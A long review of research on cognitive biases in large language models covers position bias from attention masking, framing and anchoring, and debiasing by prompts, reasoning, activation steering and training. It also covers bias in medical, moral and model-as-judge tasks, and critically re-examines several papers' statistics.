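Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that under masking alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. They also trained small networks to look up a label in a list. The right entry was equally likely to be in any position, but the networks did better when it came early, and adding layers strengthened this preference. Signals that mark the distance between tokens weakened the preference by favoring recent tokens.

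Researchers disagree about why models often neglect the middle of a long text. Wu and colleagues found this pattern only when the training data favored both ends of the list. But Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2 and attributed it to masking combined with residual connections. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also show that residual connections can keep the first token from dominating completely. Training data may strengthen or weaken a tendency that the architecture creates before training.

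Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, removed the effect of document order in full-sized models. They let attention run in both directions between the documents in a prompt, and ordered the documents by the model's attention instead of their place in the prompt. The result confirms that order affects the model through masking and position signals, but it cannot show why a normal model prefers one position to another, because the method withholds the original order from the model.

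Masking also cannot explain why "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" lead to different choices. Any explanation of biases that depend on meaning must involve what the model learned.

### Reasoning models

Neither study by Itzhak and colleagues included a reasoning model. The masking argument should still apply to any reasoning model that uses masking, although written reasoning may change how much the original order matters.

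The most direct evidence on training comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares how reasoning and conversational models choose between gambles. In OLMo 3, the two types already differed after initial tuning on example responses, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning changed their choices systematically. The example responses may therefore affect these choices more than DPO or reinforcement learning does, but this inference rests on successive versions of one model family.

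Gupta and colleagues also had Tulu 3 8B, a non-reasoning model, reason before answering. On arithmetic problems, the share of correct answers it abandoned because of a cue fell from 84% to 10%. On knowledge questions, the share fell only from 92% to 64%, probably because a model can recalculate an arithmetic answer from the question but cannot derive a missing fact from it.

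## Attempts to reduce the biases

Debiasing means changing the prompt, the model or the procedure to reduce a bias. Researchers have added instructions to prompts, let models reason for longer, and changed the models themselves, through training or while they run.

A lower bias score does not always mean that a remedy worked. Suppose an anchor moves a model's average answer from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, a signed bias score of +0.20. A remedy that brings the anchored answer back to 4 removes the bias, but one that pushes it down to 2 overcorrects. The score is then −0.20, and the anchor has as much influence as before, in the opposite direction. A remedy may also work on the tested wording but fail when a user phrases the same anchor differently.

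### Naming the bias in the prompt

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, borrowed two instructions from crowdsourcing, where researchers use them to get less biased answers from online workers. AwaRe (Awareness Reminder) names a bias and tells the model to be aware of it when answering. SoPro (Social Projection) tells the model to answer as it believes most people would.

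GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to judge which of two answers to a question was better. They judged each pair twice, with one irrelevant feature changed, for a total of 12,000 judgments per bias. To test for the bandwagon effect, the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer, and then that most people preferred the other. The table shows how often the models sided with the supposed majority both times:

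| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Asks for reasons | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| AwaRe | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| SoPro | 95.5% | 25.5% |

AwaRe halved the effect in GPT-3.5 and cut it by a third in GPT-4. A model unaffected by the majority view would score 0%, and one that chose between two options at random would score 25%.

Sumita and colleagues conclude that SoPro has little effect, but it nearly doubled GPT-3.5's bandwagon effect. This is unsurprising, because the prompt contained a statement of what most people preferred, followed by an instruction to answer as most people would.

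AwaRe did little to reduce the other five biases, most of which were weaker to begin with. GPT-4 chose the same position regardless of the order of the answers in 15.2% of pairs without the reminder and 15.3% with it. The reminder only shifted some of its preference from the first position to the second. Without AwaRe, GPT-4 favored longer answers by 3.1 percentage points over an even split; with it, GPT-4 favored shorter ones by 1.1 points. GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers grew with the reminder.

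AwaRe also requires the user to know in advance which bias to expect. A user who notices an irrelevant majority opinion in a prompt could delete it instead.

### General instructions on newer models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested broader instructions, such as a request to think carefully and consider only the objective facts. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. The effect depended on the type of task:

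| Task | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions with a list of options | Position independence | +40.5 |
| Questions that invite social stereotypes | Accuracy | +5.9 |
| Comparing two AI answers | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Managerial judgments | Accuracy | −4.4 |

The paper prints these changes with percent signs, but they are in percentage points, calculated as the rate with the instruction minus the rate without it. For hyperbolic discounting, one of the managerial biases, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. The paper lists this as −21.0%, although accuracy fell by about half.

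The large improvement on opinion questions is less impressive than it looks. Position independence is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

where p is how often the model picks the first option. Without the instruction, the three models picked it about 78% of the time. Many of the questions had more than two options, so a model with no preference for any position would pick the first one only 36.8% of the time. The formula gives that model a score of 0.74, but gives a perfect score to a model that picks the first option half the time.

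In the published example, the debiased prompt also changed the order of the options. The original question listed "get better" first among three predictions about living standards, and the debiased version listed it last. A model that answered "get better" both times would appear to have lost its preference for the first option. Some of the 40.5 points may therefore come from the reordering rather than the instruction.

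The 4.4-point drop in accuracy on managerial judgments, taken from the tests by Malberg and colleagues, is also hard to interpret. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the control prompt. If the model gave its control answers without the instruction, as the examples suggest, a lower match rate does not necessarily mean more bias. Suppose that without the instruction, a model estimates a 60% chance of success in the control version and 70% in the treatment version. With the instruction, it estimates 50% in both. The bias has disappeared, but the 50% answer would count as inaccurate because it does not match the original 60%.

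The results give no reason to expect that a general instruction to be objective will improve a model's judgments. Among the 30 managerial biases, such an instruction raised accuracy on the framing effect from 17.7% to 24.3% but lowered it on the disposition effect from 82.4% to 62.8%. Telling models to think like a rational investor added only a few points in the survey by Bini and colleagues.

### Warnings against hints that are always wrong

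If a model wrote a warning for each prompt, users would not have to spot the bias themselves. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues presented such a method in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. They started with 937 yes-or-no questions and added a sentence suggesting the wrong answer. The sentence gave the user's opinion, cited a recent news article, or said that everyone else had chosen that answer. The reasoning model QwQ then identified the type of bias and wrote a warning, which the researchers placed after the misleading prompt.

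The warnings raised the average accuracy of all five models tested: GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V2, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better with both the hint and the warning than with neither. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues conclude that the warnings made the models reason more carefully.

Overcorrection could also raise accuracy after a warning, because the hints were always wrong. Rejecting the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one. Suppose a model answers 75% of the questions correctly without a hint, and a warning leads it to reject the hinted answer 90% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 90%, even if it no longer reasons about the question. If the hints were right, rejecting them at the same rate would lower its accuracy to 10%. Researchers could distinguish careful reasoning from automatic rejection by including correct hints.

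The method may also depend on the tested wording. QwQ identified majority claims perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00, but each type of bias had a single template, so this result shows little about how well it recognizes such claims in general. It scored only 0.12 when the hint was the user's own opinion, usually classifying those prompts as unbiased. The warnings also helped least against user opinions. Hints did more damage when they came in a follow-up message after the model had answered, but the researchers did not test warnings in that setting.

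### Longer reasoning

Psychologists who distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking expect deliberation to correct biases. If a model's written reasoning works similarly, more reasoning should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026, using 30 vignettes from the set by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases.

The seven models came from four families. The study compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 with its reasoning on and off, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with an ordinary one. Across the 12,350 calls, the study capped the reasoning at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, but the models' actual use was very different:

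| Model | Cap of 0 | Cap of 1,024 | Cap of 4,096 | Cap of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The calls went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers. Claude stayed within the cap and usually stopped well short of it. GPT-5.1 accepts only a general level of effort, and the three positive caps all led to about the same amount of reasoning. Reasoning could not be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token cap in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Kraishan therefore analyzed the number of tokens each model actually used, and left out the calls in which these two models reasoned despite the request not to.

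The reasoning models had slightly higher bias magnitudes than their counterparts in all four families, but the average difference of +0.031 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157). Any benefit from reasoning is likely to be small. Even the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010, while GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary Qwen3 had magnitudes between 0.24 and 0.29 without reasoning.

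Bias magnitude also did not reliably fall when a model reasoned for longer. In Claude, the only model that reasoned substantially longer when the cap on reasoning was raised, bias magnitude stayed flat from 0 to about 800 tokens of reasoning. In GPT-5.1 it rose slightly, but that comparison is mostly between some reasoning and none.

These averages include the loss-aversion test, on which a model can look more biased just because its reasoning led it to the option with the higher expected value. This matters because loss aversion had by far the largest average score of the six biases:

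| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Corrected p | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 | Human, in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 | Reversed in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 | Reversed in all seven, not significant |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 | Reversed in all seven, not significant |
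| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 | Reversed in all seven, not significant |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 | Near zero |

### Have newer models overcorrected?

Kraishan suggests that training may have caused the reversed scores. Earlier work found that human-like errors faded between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and further training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutral into the opposite bias.

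The framing test provides the best evidence, because its two prompts state the same fact. A score of −0.336 means the models shifted by about a third of the scale in the opposite direction from people.

Kraishan's result is surprising because the 2024 models tested by Malberg and colleagues averaged +0.41 on framing. Training may have reversed the effect since then, but a scoring mistake would also flip the sign for all seven models. Kraishan reports following the benchmark's scoring rules and has released the data, so other researchers can check the scoring.

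Even if the reversal is real, the study cannot show that training caused it. To find out, researchers would have to test successive versions of one model and see whether its score falls from positive to negative. The reversal also appeared in the non-reasoning models, so longer reasoning is not needed to produce it.

### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also tested a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It lowered the anchoring score by an average of 0.015 (p = .057), which is about 9% of the 0.163 anchoring effect, or 0.15 of an option on an 11-point scale. Five of the seven models improved, while DeepSeek-V3 got worse. The instruction did not remove the bias, but it may be worth testing further because it is easy to add to a prompt.

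The score fell on all five anchoring vignettes, but the result was not statistically significant. If the instruction made no difference, the chance of all five scores moving in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. A test that counts only the direction of each change therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold with five vignettes. Testing more vignettes could show whether the small effect and the reversals of escalation, confirmation and loss aversion are real.

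The study also provides little evidence about very long reasoning, because no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any vignette at any setting, and Claude and GPT-5.1 used far fewer. The models might do better if they reasoned for much longer, but raising the cap did not lengthen their reasoning that much.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

Other studies are more favorable to reasoning. Knipper and colleagues found that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than ordinary models. These models could still have shown a reversed framing effect, shifting in the opposite direction from humans, because the scoring counted only human-like choices as biased.

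The conflict over anchoring is harder to resolve. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which the selling model tried to anchor the buyer. Reasoning models were less susceptible, which the researchers take as a sign that long reasoning weakens anchoring. But an opening price is an obvious tactic, so a model that reasons about the seller's motives has grounds to discount it that it lacks when a budget question mentions a number in passing.

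Reasoning also helps when a model can work out the answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested whether words such as "more" and "less" bias models when they compare quantities. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced errors in the direction the word suggested, bringing most error rates below 30%. Models often solved the problem correctly but repeated the misleading word in their answer, which accounts for some of the remaining errors.

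Reasoning can increase bias when there is no right answer to calculate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly four small models preferred an option because of its position, on a scale where 0 means no preference. Asking the models for an explanation before they chose raised the value from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B, and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it changed the value from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger preference in the opposite direction.

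Reasoning probably corrects a bias when it gives the model a way to check its answer, which would explain the mixed results. A model can convert a death rate into a survival rate, for example, but it cannot calculate the right share of a marketing budget. The same limit appeared in the LoFa experiment, where step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4 against most fallacies but not against appeals to invented authorities.

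### Steering a model while it runs

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce biases by changing the models' activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a network. This requires access to the model's internals, so they could use Llama and Qwen but not GPT-4o-mini. The method, called activation steering, works as follows:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts. One version encourages the model to trust a mental shortcut, and the other warns that the shortcut can mislead.
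2. They record the activations for both versions at a chosen layer and subtract the average for the warnings from the average for the encouragements. The result is a direction, v.
3. While the model answers new questions, they change each activation h to

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change.

Finding a meaningful direction was difficult. In the first attempt, only one version of each prompt contained an extra instruction, and a simple classifier could tell the versions apart almost perfectly even at the earliest layer because it was detecting the instruction rather than a bias. In the final pairs, both versions had an instruction of the same length. The direction may still represent what a prompt says about shortcuts rather than the model's tendency to use them.

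The paper reports that steering reduced biased responses by 26% to 32%, with almost no loss of ability in Llama. But those reductions came from much stronger settings than the researchers used to test the models' abilities on 25 benchmarks:

| Model and bias type | α for the 26–32% reduction | α in the ability tests | Bias reduction at that α | Average change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
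| Llama, judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Llama, information order | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information order | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

Llama kept its abilities at a setting that reduced bias by only 5–9%. Qwen's scores fell by 19 points on average when it was steered against judgment biases, and by about 50 points on a test of medical knowledge. The benchmarks do not show how much ability would be lost at the full 26–32% reduction in bias.

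An earlier trial suggests that the loss of accuracy could be severe. On ten trivial questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy dropped from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5. Strengths of 3 to 8 eliminated biased responses. A model that can no longer answer simple questions may score zero for bias because its answers no longer depend on the prompt.

If the learned direction represents a bias, subtracting it should reduce the bias score more than subtracting a random one. At a strength of 1.5, their effects were statistically indistinguishable in all eight combinations of model and bias type, and the random directions did slightly better in three. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that disrupting the activations in almost any direction reduces the bias score, but maintain that the learned directions have a small advantage overall.

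The attention-head experiment by Gupta and colleagues passed a similar check. But their method needs activations from a version of the prompt without the misleading cue, and a user who had that version could give the model that version instead.

### Training against biases

Training could spare users from adding warnings or adjusting activations. One approach is to change how models learn from human raters. RLHF commonly assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

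P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))),

where r is the quality of each response and β represents how reliably the rater picks the better one. When β is close to 0, the choice is close to a coin toss and says little about quality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to comparisons in which raters are likely to be biased. The method remained effective on two test datasets even when a large share of the ratings were biased. It can correct only errors that come from the raters, however, and many tendencies appear to originate in pretraining.

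*Debias It Yourself* (September 2026) instead adapts procedures that psychologists developed to help people. Guided self-revision, in which a model reconsiders its own answer, produced the most consistent improvements, and the models kept their general reasoning ability. That is a better result than steering achieved with Qwen, although the models could still have overcorrected.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method that deals most directly with overcorrection. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people agree. A cue should not help the model predict which answer earns a reward. If a hint on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, always following it earns a reward half the time, and so does always rejecting it, so the model can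 do better only by working out the answer.

After training, the model was more accurate when the cues were misleading and no less accurate when they were right. This is good evidence that it had not simply learned to distrust all cues. The experiment with warnings did not include this comparison. Training on majority claims alone also made the model more resistant to appeals to authority and irrelevant distractions, so the improvement was not limited to one wording.

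These results come from one small model and from cues that researchers can add to a question or leave out. Framing is harder to train against in this way because the bias comes from how the prompt describes the outcomes. A developer could reward a model for choosing the same programme whether the prompt mentions survivors or deaths, but a model that always picked the first option would also get the reward.

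## Biases in medical, moral and evaluation tasks

Surveys based on general vignettes do not show whether the same biases appear when a model advises a doctor, answers a moral question or grades another model's work. Researchers have built tests that resemble each of these uses. Nearly all these tests show only that an irrelevant feature changed a model's answer. A few medical experiments also measure what people decide after reading wrong advice. None of the studies below traced patient harm to a model's cognitive bias.

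### Medical cases with the same facts

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on clinical vignettes for ten biases. Each vignette had two versions, and both gave the same clinical facts. The models played 500 synthetic clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location, and gave their recommendations in their own words. GPT-4 showed a bias on nine of the ten vignettes, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. Four of its results were:

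| Bias | The two versions | GPT-4's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Lung cancer surgery described by survival or by mortality | 75% and 12% recommended surgery |
| Primacy effect | Case begins with coughing up blood or with a history of lung disease | 100% and 26% listed a blood clot in the lung |
| Hindsight bias | Patient did badly or did well | 85% and 0% called the treatment inappropriate |
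| Base-rate neglect (ignoring how common a disease is) | Disease common or rare | 94% and 93% calculated the probability correctly |

The framing gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier studies. GPT-4 did much better than physicians on base-rate calculations, which physicians often get wrong.

The comparison with physicians is loose because the physicians answered a similar question in other studies, while the 500 synthetic clinicians were all prompts to one model, GPT-4. None of the synthetic clinicians' traits made a significant difference, so their answers are close to repeated samples from GPT-4 on a single vignette and are weak evidence about other operations. Gemini showed no framing effect on the same vignette. When the doctor in a vignette was under pressure to order a test, Gemini became less likely to order it, the opposite of the human pattern.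 Both GPT-4 and the Gemini model tested are long out of date.

Evidence on recent models is harder to interpret. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, from August 2026, includes a taxonomy of biases in medical answers. In its example of anchoring, a patient with known epilepsy collapses and a heart tracing shows complete heart block. The model answers "seizure". Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but one wrong answer cannot confirm it, because a model that had not learned that heart block causes collapse would make the same mistake. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would have to remove the epilepsy from the case and ask again.

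### Misleading sentences added to a case

A misleading sentence in a case description can also lead a model to a wrong answer. To test this, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, built BiasMedQA. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence that pointed to a wrong answer. They used seven types of sentence, including a claim that most colleagues believed the wrong answer and a claim that doctors usually make that diagnosis. They tested six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

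GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 67.9% when an added sentence mentioned a recent patient with the wrong diagnosis, and to 62.7% when the sentence said the wrong diagnosis was the usual one. GPT-3.5 fell from 49.7% to 23.9% when the sentence said colleagues favored the wrong answer. Schmidgall and colleagues report that misleading sentences reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy by 37.4% on average. This must be a relative drop, to about 31%, because a drop of 37.4 percentage points would leave an average of 12.3%, below the model's worst score.

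Some of these drops reflect reasonable trust. In a hospital, both the opinion of most colleagues and the frequency of a disease are evidence about a diagnosis. The mistake is to let such a sentence outweigh the symptoms. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first. No group of physicians answered the same altered questions.

Schmidgall and colleagues also tried several remedies. After seeing one example of a mistake caused by relying on a recent patient's case, GPT-4 scored 74.2%, higher than its score on the original questions. The model may simply have learned to reject the hint, as may happen with other warnings against hints that are always wrong.

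A hospital can keep colleagues' opinions out of a prompt, but it has to describe the case in some words and in some order. Errors caused by wording or order, like those in the lung cancer vignette, are therefore harder to prevent.

Patients can supply false leads too. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 study of widely used commercial models, simulated a patient who held to a wrong self-diagnosis throughout a consultation. Its authors caution that this is a stress test and may overestimate errors in routine use, where patients are usually less insistent. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, from July 2026, includes 415 items on medical bias. Physicians chose 304 from an existing dataset because they were the most likely to expose unequal treatment, and three clinicians wrote the other 111 to elicit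 as much bias as possible. A model's failure rate on these items is therefore also a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary cases.

### Moral dilemmas: inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, looked for two biases in moral advice. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would lead to an equal or better outcome. Yes–no bias is a preference for either "yes" or "no" as an answer, regardless of what that answer means in the question.

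*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People were slightly sensitive to the wording but did not favor "no". Both biases reappeared when the researchers tested the models on rewritten dilemmas, comparing their answers with those of 474 other people, and on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

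To measure omission bias, a tester needs two versions of a dilemma in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a badly injured deer:

| Question | If you answer "yes" | If you answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Your friend is waiting for instructions. Will you have him euthanize the deer? | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
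| Your friend is about to euthanize the deer. Will you stop him? | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

Someone who wants to end the suffering answers "yes" and then "no". Someone who opposes euthanasia answers "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" twice accepts whatever was going to happen anyway, and Lee and colleagues count it as omission bias. They count "yes" twice as action bias. Their October 2026 results for 218 such pairs were:

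| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A coin toss would give 25%, 25% and 50%. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action instead.

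The percentages overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected hard cases. They had a language model answer 657 dilemmas as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the dilemmas on which these characters disagreed. The eight models answered "no" twice in about 30% of the selected pairs, but in only about 17% of a random sample from all 657. The test also cannot distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both questions, as in the deer example.

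### What a yes-or-no answer mixes together

A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, favors the word itself, or favors the word's position in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million calls. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Half the prompts listed "yes" first, and the other half listed "no" first.

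Let d be the probability that a model supports the course when "yes" is the supporting answer, minus the same probability when "no" is. A model with a settled view scores 0. If d₁ is the result with "yes" listed first and d₂ the result with "no" listed first, then

word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a d₁ of −0.91, close to the minimum of −1. Of this, −0.70 comes from a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias toward the option listed last. When "no" is listed first, the two biases partly cancel, and d₂ is −0.49.

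Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label had which meaning. Sonnet 4.5 no longer had a clear preference. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no questions (−0.08), but with neutral labels it showed a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict. It leaned toward approving when asked whether it approved and toward opposing when asked whether it opposed. An audit that only reversed the yes-or-no question would not have detected this bias.

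Newer models therefore still show the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. Each of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one effect, though the effects were all small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. Each estimate rests on at most 18 dilemmas, and Huang did not correct for the number of effects tested, so the smaller effects may be due to chance. Huang also found a way around the problem by having the models state their decisions in free text and a second model record which course they had chosen. These decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of the same courses on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87).

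Two studies from 2025 had already shown how much the answer format matters. People tend to agree with survey questions, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models do not hold up.

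Cheung and colleagues also looked for the origin of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. Since Centaur was also tuned, the results suggest that the biases come from chatbot training rather than tuning in general, at least in this model family.

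Maier told Dolan that the researchers had not examined how users react to the models' advice, and that it is still unknown whether the advice sways their judgments.

### How a model grades two answers

Developers often use one model to grade the output of others, because human graders cost time and money. The judge's prompt typically contains a question, two anonymous answers and an instruction to choose the better one. To detect position bias, a tester asks twice and swaps the answers in between. Suppose the judge first sees answer X above answer Y, then Y above X:

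| First choice | Second choice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Prefers X |
| Y | Y | Prefers Y |
| X | Y | Chose the first position both times |
| Y | X | Chose the last position both times |

A judge that chose by coin toss would produce each row 25% of the time. The last two rows add up to the share of pairs without a stable verdict, and the difference between them shows which position the judge favors.

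In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied this test to 16 models that judged one another's answers to 50 questions. ChatGPT chose the answer shown first both times in 38% of pairs and the answer shown last in 3%. For GPT-4 the figures were 17% and 6%. Koo and colleagues called a judge biased if it exceeded the rate expected from random choice, about 24%, so GPT-4 passed. But when its verdict changed with the order, it favored the first position by almost three to one. The random rate is a lenient standard, because a good judge's verdicts should change with the order far less often than random choices would.

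In two other tests, the prompt claimed that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, or added an irrelevant remark, such as that one of the systems likes to eat oranges. Crowdworkers judged a smaller sample of pairs under the same conditions. The table shows how often each judge went along with the irrelevant feature. For position, it gives the more common direction:

| Irrelevant feature | People | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Vicuna 13B |
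|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 20% | 17% | 38% | 32% |
| Claimed majority | 47% | 0% | 86% | 81% |
| Irrelevant remark | 35% | 0% | 6% | 78% |

Koo and colleagues conclude that most models are more biased than people, but their results support this in only two of three tests. Of the 16 models, 15 exceeded the human rate of bias for position and 11 for the claimed majority, but only seven for the irrelevant remark. GPT-4 was less biased than people in all three tests.

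The benchmark also tested whether judges favor their own answers. GPT-4 did so in 78% of comparisons, but Koo and colleagues acknowledge that its answers may have been better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, from October 2026, avoids this ambiguity for some biases by using questions with known answers. To test for deference to authority, for example, a model adds invented citations and scholarly jargon to a wrong answer. A judge that prefers this answer to the correct one has made a mistake, regardless of style.

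### Judges that reason

Researchers have since extended these tests to reasoning models. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers biases from position, claimed majorities, appeals to authority and distractions, and develops a prompt to counter all four. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judges with reasoning turned on and off, using 1,000 examples from a standard benchmark, and favors reasoning, as its title indicates. It tests for position bias by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

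That check is necessary, but it misses some biases. A judge that always picks the longer answer will pick it in either order and look consistent. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, from October 2026, therefore tests seven language-model judges for nine biases, including a failure to notice logical errors when the final result is correct. That failure matters to anyone who uses a model to grade reasoning. The paper also cites work in which invented references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models, so replacing the model with a person would not remove every bias.

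The studies of LLM judges show that biases change their verdicts, which can alter how models are ranked. The studies do not measure what happens to someone who chooses a model because of a distorted ranking.

### A biased message earlier in the conversation

Most tests present a question by itself, but users often explain their own view before they ask for advice. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a biased message affects the model's later answers. They took scenarios for nine biases from the set by Malberg and colleagues and ran the control and treatment prompts in three conditions: with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a user message that displayed one of the nine biases. Pairing each user bias with each model bias gave 81 combinations, with 300 messages for each.

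If m is the bias score in a given condition, the total change is

|m_biased| − |m_none| = (|m_neutral| − |m_none|) + (|m_biased| − |m_neutral|).

The first term on the right is the effect of having any earlier message, and the second is the effect of its biased content. The eight models date from 2024, although the study appeared in August 2026:

| Model | No message | Effect of any message | Effect of biased content | Total change |
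|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
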